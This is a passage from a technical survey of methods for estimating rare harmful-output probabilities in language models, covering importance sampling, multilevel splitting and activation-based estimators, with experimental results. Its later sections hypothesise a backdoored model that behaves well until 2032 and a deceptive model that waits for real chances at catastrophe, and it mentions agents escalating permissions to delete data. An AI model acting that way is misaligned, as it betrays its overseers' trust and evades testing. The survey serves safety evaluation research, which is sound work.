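Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹. They used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In 246 of the events, a particular token had to appear somewhere in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. For example, the word "Sorceress" appears in a 50-token continuation of "Once upon a time" with probability 6 × 10⁻⁵.

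Yang and colleagues chose these events because there is a shortcut for measuring their true probabilities. At every position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Adding up the wanted token's probability at each position until it appears gives an unbiased estimate from each reply, even if the token never appears. With about a million replies, the reference value for even the rarest event had a relative error of about 1%. They could therefore check their estimates at rates thousands of times lower than Angell and colleagues could.

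The table gives results for GPT-2 Small on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Each method had to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of tests.

| Length of reply | Replies with direct sampling | Replies after training the proposal | Saving in computing time, training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 1,660-fold |
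| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |

For 50-token replies, this reduced the estimated computing time for one event from about 25 days to 37 minutes. With training included, the saving for these events stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level Yang and colleagues plotted. For 10-token events in the same range, Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 replies after training. This was four times as many as GPT-2 Small needed, but far fewer than the 135 million needed for direct sampling.

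Small samples didn't quite bring the error within a factor of ten, which is already a generous margin. With 128 replies after training, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small's rarest events averaged a factor of about 15. Such an estimate is still informative for a probability near 10⁻⁹, because a developer with a billion uses a day could tell whether to expect about one failure a day or about a thousand.

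The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in a set order, the rarest event had a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the saving was 35-fold after accounting for training. When three words could appear in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover every ordering.

Training also makes the method a poor choice for failures that aren't very rare. For the three-word sequence with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the whole process took more than twice as much computing time as direct sampling. For the next sequence, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵, it took less time than direct sampling. Each proposal took 38,400 replies to train, nearly four times the budget of 10,000 in the running example. Those replies come from the modified copy rather than the target, but the tester still has to generate and label them.

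### From single words to harmful behaviour

Neither experiment shows how accurate importance sampling is for a harmful reply with a probability of 10⁻⁷. Yang and colleagues used artificial events, and Angell and colleagues studied realistic failures but had weak reference values. Yang and colleagues got accurate reference values from a shortcut that works only when the tester can define the event as the appearance of particular tokens. Harmful advice can take countless forms, so it can't be defined that way.

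The same difficulty affects the surrogate score. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding something the failure requires, such as issuing the delete command. Many of the resulting runs would be harmless because the agent would lack the permissions, but these would only waste part of the sample. A score that did not reward some ways of deleting the data would be worse, because the proposal might then hardly ever produce them. In a small test, they used a proposal trained for one word to estimate the probability of related events that needed extra words or allowed alternatives. The estimates were less accurate for events that differed more from the training event.

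Length is the other obstacle, because every token sampled before the proposal switches back to the target adds a factor to the weight. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. The replies in Yang and colleagues' experiments had at most 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues also give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns, but haven't tested them. Switching early keeps the weights stable only if the first few tokens can make the failure likely. If an agent fails because of a bad decision halfway through a long task, the tester would have to steer it at that point without knowing in advance where that point is.

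## Approaching a rare failure through more frequent intermediate events

Importance sampling makes failures common by changing the model that writes the replies. Splitting leaves the model's probabilities alone and approaches the failure in stages. Each stage keeps the samples that have come closest to failing, copies them, and continues from the copies. The idea is that a rare failure is often the end of a series of steps, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened.

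### From radiation shields to a product of probabilities

The method came from research on nuclear radiation shielding. In *Particle histories for plane slabs* (Kahn, 1948), Herman Kahn of RAND used random sampling to estimate how much radiation passes through a shield. If the shield stops nearly every particle, simulating particles one at a time wastes nearly all the computation. Kahn and Theodore Harris described a remedy in *Monte Carlo Method* (1951), symposium proceedings edited by Householder, Forsythe and Germond. The physicist divides the shield into layers. When a simulated particle reaches a new layer, several copies replace it, share its weight and travel on independently.

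The mathematics needs a series of events A₁, A₂, …, A_K, each contained in the one before, with the failure itself as the last. For a toxic reply, A₁ might be a toxicity score above 1, A₂ a score above 2, and so on. Since every reply in A₂ is also in A₁,

P(A₂ given A₁) = P(A₂)/P(A₁).

Multiplying the probabilities of all the stages cancels everything except the last numerator:

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A_K given A_{K−1}).

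The tester estimates each factor by the share of samples that pass that stage, then multiplies the shares. With N samples at each stage and a probability p_j of passing stage j, the relative error in the ideal case is given by

(relative error)² ≈ (1/N) × Σ (1 − p_j)/p_j.

In the running example, p is 10⁻⁵. Suppose five stages each have a probability of 0.1, and the tester uses 1,000 samples per stage. Each term of the sum is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the squared relative error is 45/1,000 and the relative error is about 21%. With direct sampling, the same 5,000 samples would contain 0.05 failures on average, and the tester would need about 2.2 million samples to reach the same relative error.

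*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Guyader, 2016) shows that the error is smallest when every stage has the same probability. The number of stages matters much less, as long as there are several.

| Stages (5,000 samples in total, p = 10⁻⁵) | Probability of each stage | Relative error, ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct sampling) | 0.00001 | 447% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 29% |
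| 5 | 0.1 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 25% |

### Setting the thresholds from the samples

A tester rarely knows in advance which thresholds will give equal stages. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, proposed choosing them during the test. In the usual version of this method, adaptive multilevel splitting, a score measures how close each sample is to failure:

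1. The tester draws N samples from the original distribution and scores them.
2. The tester sets the threshold at the score that the top tenth reach.
3. The tester discards the other nine tenths and copies the survivors until there are N samples again.
4. The tester makes small random changes to each copy and rejects any change that takes it below the threshold. A standard acceptance rule, Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the samples in the right proportions.
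5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches the failure itself. The estimate is 0.1 for each completed stage, multiplied by the share of the final samples that fail.

The changes in step 4 form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. Without these changes, the tester would have many identical copies of a few survivors. According to Guyader's analysis, choosing the thresholds from the samples does not reduce precision when N is large.

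The 21% in the example assumes that the samples at every stage are independent draws from everything that passed the previous stage. Copies are not independent, and they may still be close to their common ancestor after a few small changes. Guyader's full formula therefore has an extra term for how unequal the survivors' chances of eventual failure are. Suppose that only 1% of first-stage survivors can lead to failure, and that later changes never give the others a chance of failing. Of the 100 survivors in the first stage, only one on average can then lead to failure, and the relative error rises from 21% to about 100%.

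Making more changes to each copy reduces this dependence, but the tester has to run the model again to score each change. The example takes 5,000 runs with one change per copy. With 1,000, it takes about 4 million, more than direct sampling needs for the same precision.

### Image classifiers

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied adaptive splitting to neural networks to estimate the chance that random changes to the pixels of one image would make a classifier mislabel it. Their score was the classifier's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the right one, which rises smoothly towards zero as the image gets closer to being mislabelled.

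Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Other researchers had already proved which of 500 safety properties the network could violate. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that could be violated, while ten billion direct samples missed the eight rarest. Both methods correctly estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Splitting would have kept setting thresholds forever for these, so they stopped each run once its estimate, which can only fall, dropped below a preset floor.

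They then tested larger image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters. The estimates matched those from direct sampling where failures were common enough to check. For the largest network, direct sampling took about an hour and splitting took 5 to 15 minutes. Higher-resolution images and rarer failures required more random changes, up to 2,000 per sample at each stage.

Webb and colleagues also used splitting to track how a network's robustness changed during training. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also became more robust to changes of up to 0.2, but after about 20 rounds its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall.

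The method suits images because a tester can change pixels slightly, whereas changing one word in a reply can alter its whole meaning. But a language model writes from left to right, so a tester can stop a reply partway, copy it, and let the model finish each copy. The model's randomness then varies the replies, as small pixel changes vary the images.

### Copying partial replies

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this with a method from molecular simulation. They estimate a single prompt's elicitation probability. The model starts N replies, called walkers, each with weight 1/N. At regular checkpoints, the tester does the following:

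1. The target model extends every walker by some tokens, using its ordinary probabilities.
2. The tester sorts the walkers into bins that are meant to separate promising partial replies from unpromising ones.
3. The tester gives each occupied bin about the same number of walkers. Copies fill a bin that has too few, and a bin with too many loses some. The new walkers in a bin share its total weight equally.

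Suppose 98 of 100 walkers look harmless and two look as if they could end in failure. Resampling leaves 50 walkers in each bin. The harmless-looking walkers have a total weight of 0.98 and the others 0.02, so half the walkers now continue from openings that the model writes 2% of the time. The final estimate is the total weight of the walkers that end in failure.

This estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, though badly chosen bins increase its variance. If a walker has weight w in a bin with total weight W, and the tester draws n new walkers from that bin with chances proportional to weight, the walker gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the copies is w. Resampling therefore leaves the expected weight of every partial reply unchanged, and the model still writes every continuation with its original probabilities.

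The best bins would group partial replies by their chance of ending in failure, which the tester doesn't know. At early checkpoints, partial replies are often too short for the judge to score, so Liu and colleagues group those with similar internal representations (activations). At later checkpoints, they group them by the judge's score.

They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, with a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. They used a toxicity classifier to define failure. Each run used 14,336 samples, and about a million direct samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The last column compares the number of samples direct sampling would need for the same variance with the number used.

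| How the bins were chosen | Average estimate | Spread of single runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Judge's score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layers 3 and final, latest token, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 2.02 |
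| Layer 4, average over tokens, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

At this failure rate, a direct test of the same size would find no failures about 84% of the time. With the hybrid bins, which use representations first and scores later, only 2.9% to 8.8% of runs gave an estimate of zero. But a nonzero estimate can still be far from the true rate. Even with the best bins, the relative error of a single run was about 160%, compared with about 237% for direct sampling. A gain of 2.16 is useful but far below the roughly 440-fold gain in the ideal five-stage example. The averages of the hybrid runs are within 5% of the reference, but the reference is based on only 13 failures and has a relative error of about 28%.

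Finding many failures doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. In the runs that used the judge's score, 97.3% of the final samples were failures, yet the estimates varied more than with direct sampling. Hundreds of failing replies may descend from one lucky opening and carry little more information than that opening does. The effective sample size didn't reveal the problem either, because the formula treats copies as independent. It was 751 for these runs and 752 for the best ones.

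Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests from StrongREJECT on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. In the three categories they report in most detail, the reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%. The average of five hybrid runs was off by 14% to 26%. The average of five direct tests of the same size would have a relative error of about 7% to 9% for the two more common kinds of failure and 28% for the rarest. These results show the method works on a larger model, but not that it beats direct sampling there.

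The samples remain useful if the developer changes the definition of failure. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the run, which raised the failure rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Reusing the old samples with the hybrid bins gave average estimates within about 2% of the new reference rate, because the walkers still represented the model's whole distribution of replies.

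### Learning which partial replies to keep

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also works with a population of partial replies, but it trains a "twist function" to estimate how likely each one is to end in failure. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, address the problem that a judge may be able to score only finished replies. They want the population at each length to resemble the openings of replies that go on to fail, and they use the twist function to approximate this. The tester uses it to choose the next tokens and to decide which partial replies to copy, then corrects the weights for both.

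With a perfect twist function, every sample would end in failure with the right weight. In *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) found that a twist function is hard to train when the original model rarely produces the wanted output, because most samples give no useful signal. They address this by repeatedly training the model on its own improved samples, which gradually makes the output more common.

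In the tests by Liu and colleagues, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an estimate of zero in 12.5% of the story runs. Its average estimate of 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ was close to the reference, but individual runs varied about twice as much as with the best bins. For requests about illegal goods, where the true rate was about one in 400, all five runs gave an estimate of zero. Four of the same researchers had proposed a version with adaptive levels in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026). Like Weighted Ensemble, this version estimates the probability of a rare reply to a fixed prompt, but it relies on a learned proposal distribution.

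### Moving through prompts with text-only access

Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to prompts and need only the target model's replies. Their method, RARETRAP, represents each prompt as 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the space where a separate small model represents tokens, and the nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt. The tester can then change the numbers slightly, as Webb and colleagues changed pixels, and see whether the new prompt produces a worse reply. (Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make such changes to the target model's activations instead.)

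The failures are replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost completely. Both have natural scores that rise before the failure. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive length thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a reply reaching 20,000 tokens was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, using 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would find about one such reply on average. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 queries, and in nearly every reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens.

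These probabilities describe strings of tokens that few people would type. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Changing the small model that defines the prompts changes the quantity being estimated. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong reply was 54.5% with one small model and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs agreed with direct sampling each time. They don't claim the method is accurate for events much rarer than those they checked.

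### A population that includes attackers

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate how often a population of users will get a reply that breaks the model's safety policy when a share η of the users are attackers. No obvious score exists for closeness to a successful attack, so they take one from the internal representations of the judge, Llama Guard. The score is a reply's position along the direction in which these representations vary most. Splitting estimates the probability that the score exceeds a threshold. Labelled examples then supply the correction:

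P(failure) = P(score above threshold) × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of replies above the threshold that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that are above the threshold. The correction depends on the kind of attack. On a second kind of attack, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% after Wang and colleagues recalculated the correction with new labels.

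On the original attacks, the estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average for η of at least one in 1,000. The references were too uncertain to confirm that accuracy, with an average uncertainty of ±27.9%. The failures are also rare only because attackers are rare. Attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and Wang and colleagues assume that harmless users contribute almost nothing, so the population's failure rate is about η times the attack success rate. A tester could sample 1,000 attacks directly, estimate their success rate with a relative error of 14% or less, and multiply by η.

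Wang and colleagues also prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This holds no matter when the tester stops, provided the samples at each stage don't overstate that stage's probability on average. The estimate could still be far too low, which is usually the bigger worry for a safety tester.

### Cutting and regenerating finished replies

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow another method from physics, called transition path sampling. The tester takes a finished reply, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. An acceptance rule decides whether to keep the new reply or return to the old one. Instead of thresholds, the stages are distributions that favour unusual replies more and more strongly:

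P_λ(x) ∝ e^(−λφ(x)) P(x).

Here φ(x) is the property of interest. The size of λ sets how strongly the distribution favours extreme values of φ(x), and its sign sets the direction. Dorman and colleagues use ten values of λ in each direction and start sampling at each value from the last reply produced at the previous one. They then combine all the samples with an estimator called MBAR, which uses the overlap between the distributions to estimate each reply's weight under the original model.

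They studied 100-token continuations of one prompt by TinyStories-8M, an even smaller story model. One property they measured was a readability index, because a model that writes for children fails if only an adult could read its text. Each method generated about 400 million tokens, and path sampling measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Some of the most extreme continuations repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned fairly high probability to this repetition once it had begun.

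Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the estimates for the rarest events by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust those estimates only to about the right order of magnitude. The runs also used as many tokens as about four million complete replies, 400 times the budget in the running example. The basic method needs no access to the model's weights, but the tester must be able to make the model continue a reply from a chosen point.

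### Failures that give no warning

All these methods need a score that rises before the failure. Simonnet and Rolland show in *Computing rare events* that the choice of score becomes critical for physical systems with more than one dimension and little noise. A reply of hundreds of tokens can vary in far more ways than such systems.

A judge that returns only yes or no gives no such signal. This is as much an obstacle here as for the cross-entropy method. If 1,000 replies contain no failures, they all score zero and the tester has no threshold to set. A judge with a few grades helps only if the lower grades are reasonably common. If nearly every reply is a plain refusal scoring zero, even the lowest positive grade may be rare. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that properties which are almost always zero need a smoother substitute, such as a score from a reward model trained on human preferences.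 The tester then depends on the substitute score rising before real failures appear.

Some failures may also be abrupt while others build up gradually. Suppose each kind accounts for half of p in the running example, and that small changes to a gradual failure never produce an abrupt one. The first 1,000 samples have only a 0.5% chance of containing an abrupt failure, so 99.5% of runs will miss abrupt failures and give estimates around 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the true rate. In the remaining runs, the one abrupt failure passes every threshold and its copies soon replace the rest of the population, which gives an estimate of about 10⁻³, a hundred times too high. The estimates can still be right on average, but several runs will usually all give about the same wrong answer.

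Weighted Ensemble has a milder version of this problem. The harmless-looking bin keeps its full weight and the model continues its walkers as usual, so an abrupt failure can still appear there. But this is less likely than in direct sampling, because the tester has moved many of that bin's walkers elsewhere.

Copying partial replies cannot help when a failure is rare because of a single token, such as the choice between "I can" and "I can't" in the example from Angell and colleagues. Suppose a model chooses the harmful opening once in 100,000 times and then nearly always gives a harmful answer. Every partial reply before that choice is the same, and every one after it has already refused or complied. The tester can make the harmful opening more common only by changing the token probabilities, as in importance sampling. Splitting is better suited to failures that need several unlikely steps,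 such as an agent gaining extra permissions and then misusing them, but none of these experiments tested an agent.

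## Estimating from internal activations without finding a failure

Importance sampling and splitting make failures easier to find, but the tester still has to find one to get an estimate above zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats this as a basic limit on such methods, because a thorough search of all possible inputs may take far too much computation. The Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the failure probability from the model's internal structure instead.

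### Failures that no search will find

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Center's work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. Until then it behaves exactly as its developer wants, and afterwards it does something completely different. To trigger the failure early, a tester has to write an input that the model classifies as coming from 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles probably won't work, because a capable model will detect other details that don't fit.

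A cleaner example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Wu and Hilton point out that no feasible search will find an input that produces one particular code, yet the code's probability is easy to estimate. The outputs behave like random codes, so the probability is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

Knowing how a model works could therefore replace the search. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a failure requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million, so the failure probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing a failure would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but the Center calculates that measuring the conditions separately would take about 3 million. That estimate is optimistic, because with a million runs per condition there is a 75% chance that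 at least one condition never appears. However, 30 million runs would almost always be enough, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

In the 2032 example, the conditions might be three neurons that each activate on one detail of the news. A tester could randomise those details, such as the president's name, so that a few of the possible articles activate all three neurons, without needing to know which articles those are. The estimate would be above zero even if none of the articles tested triggered the failure.

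The estimate wouldn't have to be precise either. The Alignment Research Center reasons that a harmless model will almost never carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. A deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to carry one out, so its failure probability should be much higher, though still too low for sampling to detect.

### An experiment small enough to check

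Wu and Hilton tested the idea on three transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers. A model "failed" when its top choice for the next token was one particular token, such as "tree". The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, and random English or Spanish words. Each token was independent of the others, so the inputs were mostly nonsense.

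For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷, that many direct samples would have a 0.7% chance of producing it at least once.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling to look for inputs that produce the target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) favours input tokens that raise the target's logit. (A logit is the score that a model gives each possible next token, and here the highest score wins.) At position i, it draws token x with probability

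q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) × exp(s_i(x)/T).

Here p_i(x) is the token's original probability, s_i(x) is a gradient-based estimate of its average effect on the target's logit, and T controls how strongly the method favours tokens that raise that logit. ITGIS chooses the token at each position separately, so it does badly if, for example, the target appears only when the last two input tokens match.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input by the target's logit, so it can exploit such combinations. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted the steps from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for writing jailbreaks.

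Their other two methods don't need an input that produces the target. They fit a distribution to the results of ordinary samples and extend it into the tail, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. The baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest one and fits a bell curve to the gap. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the curve gives the target a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With a standard deviation of 1.67, the probability would be about 10⁻⁹, so a small error in the fit matters a great deal. (Wu and Hilton use a slightly adjusted formula.)

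Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the last activations before the logits. It splits each set of activations into a part a, which lies along one direction that matters for the target, and a remainder b, so that a and b are uncorrelated across the samples. It then combines every a with every b, which turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones (here, 4.3 billion), and estimates the target's probability as the share of synthetic activations that produce it. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

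Suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusually high, and each is that high in one in 30,000 samples. If they are independent, the true probability is about 10⁻⁹. Among 65,536 samples, about two will have high a and about two others will have high b, so the synthetic activations will contain four or five cases of the target even though the real ones contain none.

The gain depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the outcome. By Wu and Hilton's formula, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ requires roughly 30,000 samples if a and b contribute equally, and 100,000 if b contributes twice as much as a. If a alone determines the outcome, QLD needs a billion samples, the same as direct sampling.

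### Scoring the estimates

Ordinary squared error doesn't work for probabilities this small. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ for an event with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ is a thousand times too high, but its squared error is only a hundredth of that from estimating 2 × 10⁻⁵ when the truth is 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

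loss = r − ln r − 1.

A perfect estimate has r = 1 and a loss of zero. If the true probability is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ has r = 10 and a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1, or 6.7. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ has r = 0.1 and a loss of 1.4. A tenfold underestimate therefore has almost five times the loss of a tenfold overestimate, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

Importance sampling often gives zero when it finds no examples of the target. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate x to ax^c + b before scoring it, where b keeps the result above zero. They chose a, b and c using the true probabilities of the other tokens, which a tester would not have for a real model. The table gives the average losses. The constant is the best single guess for all the tokens, and it performs about as well as direct sampling would here.

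| Layers | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest loss at every model size. The better of the two samplers had a loss 36% to 45% below the constant's, compared with 18% to 32% for QLD and 3% to 5% for the bell curve. Wu and Hilton also measured squared error in the logarithm of the probability, which is easier to interpret. By this measure, estimates for the 4-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 5 with MHIS, 9 with QLD and 14 with the constant.

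When Wu and Hilton gave QLD a much larger budget, its loss fell but levelled off above the importance samplers'. They attribute this to QLD's assumption that a and b are independent, since the two are uncorrelated but can still depend on each other in other ways.

The comparison is a little unfair to QLD because QLD used the same 65,536 activations for all 256 tokens, while importance sampling needed new samples for each token, or nearly 17 million in total. QLD also beat MHIS on the Spanish words at all three model sizes. However, in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton acknowledge that more advanced samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better than either of the two they tried.

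### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu tested another method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), using the same models, input distributions and true probabilities. GA-AMLS applies splitting directly to the activations instead of looking for new inputs.

The method first runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and fits a distribution to the final activations. It then scores 2,000 of these activations by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. At each stage it keeps the top 40%, copies them, and makes small random changes that follow the fitted distribution. It stops when the target's logit is the highest. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages. These stages repeat only the final calculation, from activations to logits, so they need no further model runs.

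The choice of fitted distribution largely determines the estimate. Parulekar and Liu use Student's t distribution, which makes extreme activations more common than a bell curve does. In a test on 12 hexadecimal targets, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a bell curve, compared with 8% with Student's t and none with a distribution that had even heavier tails. They chose the type of distribution by checking it on less rare events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Its accuracy for rarer events depends on the tail keeping the same shape further out. The method may also produce activations that no text could cause.

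GA-AMLS uses few model runs but a lot of computing time. For the 2-layer model, each estimate took about seven minutes, while QLD took just over a second. The arithmetic in one GA-AMLS estimate would be enough for about seven million direct samples, which could measure a probability of 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 12%. GA-AMLS would compare better on a large model, where the final calculation is a much smaller part of each run.

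### How the cost of an error changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the Itakura–Saito loss, so that they could score zeros without first adjusting them. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, their loss for one event is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrating from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α determines how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. Without ε, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes the two kinds of error equally.

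| α | Loss if the estimate is ten times too high | Loss if it is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

Someone who pays for every false alarm might choose 1.5. Parulekar and Liu suggest values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. For any value, the loss is zero only if the estimate equals the true probability.

The best method depends on the choice of α. GA-AMLS has the lower average loss at α = 1.5, though only slightly for the 2-layer model, while QLD is much better at α = 2.

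| Layers | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, but at α = 2 overestimates incur only a small penalty. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes gives an estimate that is far too low, which incurs a very large one. On these results, a developer who fears missing a catastrophe would therefore prefer QLD.

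QLD tends to overestimate, but no one can rely on this as a safety margin. At α = 2, even an estimate of 100% for a one-in-a-billion event would have a loss of only about 20. QLD's average loss on the hexadecimal inputs was about 6,700 for the 4-layer model, so it must have greatly underestimated the probabilities of some of those tokens.

The importance samplers, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, do worst in this one, with average losses between 225 and 707 at α = 1.5. Parulekar and Liu corrected a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its results, but most of the change in ranking comes from scoring zeros directly. In their main comparison at α = 1.5, a zero for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁷ has a loss of about 330, over a hundred times the loss from a tenfold error. This penalty is debatable, because a tester can see that an estimate of zero is uninformative, whereas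 a GA-AMLS estimate that is a thousand times too low looks like any other estimate.

The true probabilities are uncertain too. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference samples contain only about four occurrences, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD at every model size, even at α = 1.5.

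### Training a model to lower the estimate

Although importance sampling performed best in their own experiment, Wu and Hilton still prefer activation-based methods because of how developers could use the estimates in training. A developer can train a model to lower any estimate that is a differentiable function of the model's weights. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Training on an activation-based estimate might also remove failures that nobody has found. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small.

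The plan requires an estimator that stays accurate under this pressure, because training can lower the estimate without lowering the real risk. Suppose the three conditions in the earlier example always occur together. The true failure probability is then 10⁻⁶, but an estimator that treats them as independent still gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is a trillion times too low. Training could push a model towards correlations that the estimator misses just as easily as towards safe behaviour.

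The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example against its own early proposal, which was to describe the distribution of activations one layer at a time. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but if the function is too complicated for the estimator to model, it treats them as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

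### From random networks to trained ones

The Center has since moved to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. (The earlier experiment was by Gabriel Wu.) Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without ever running the network on an input. For greater accuracy, it also tracks quantities that measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

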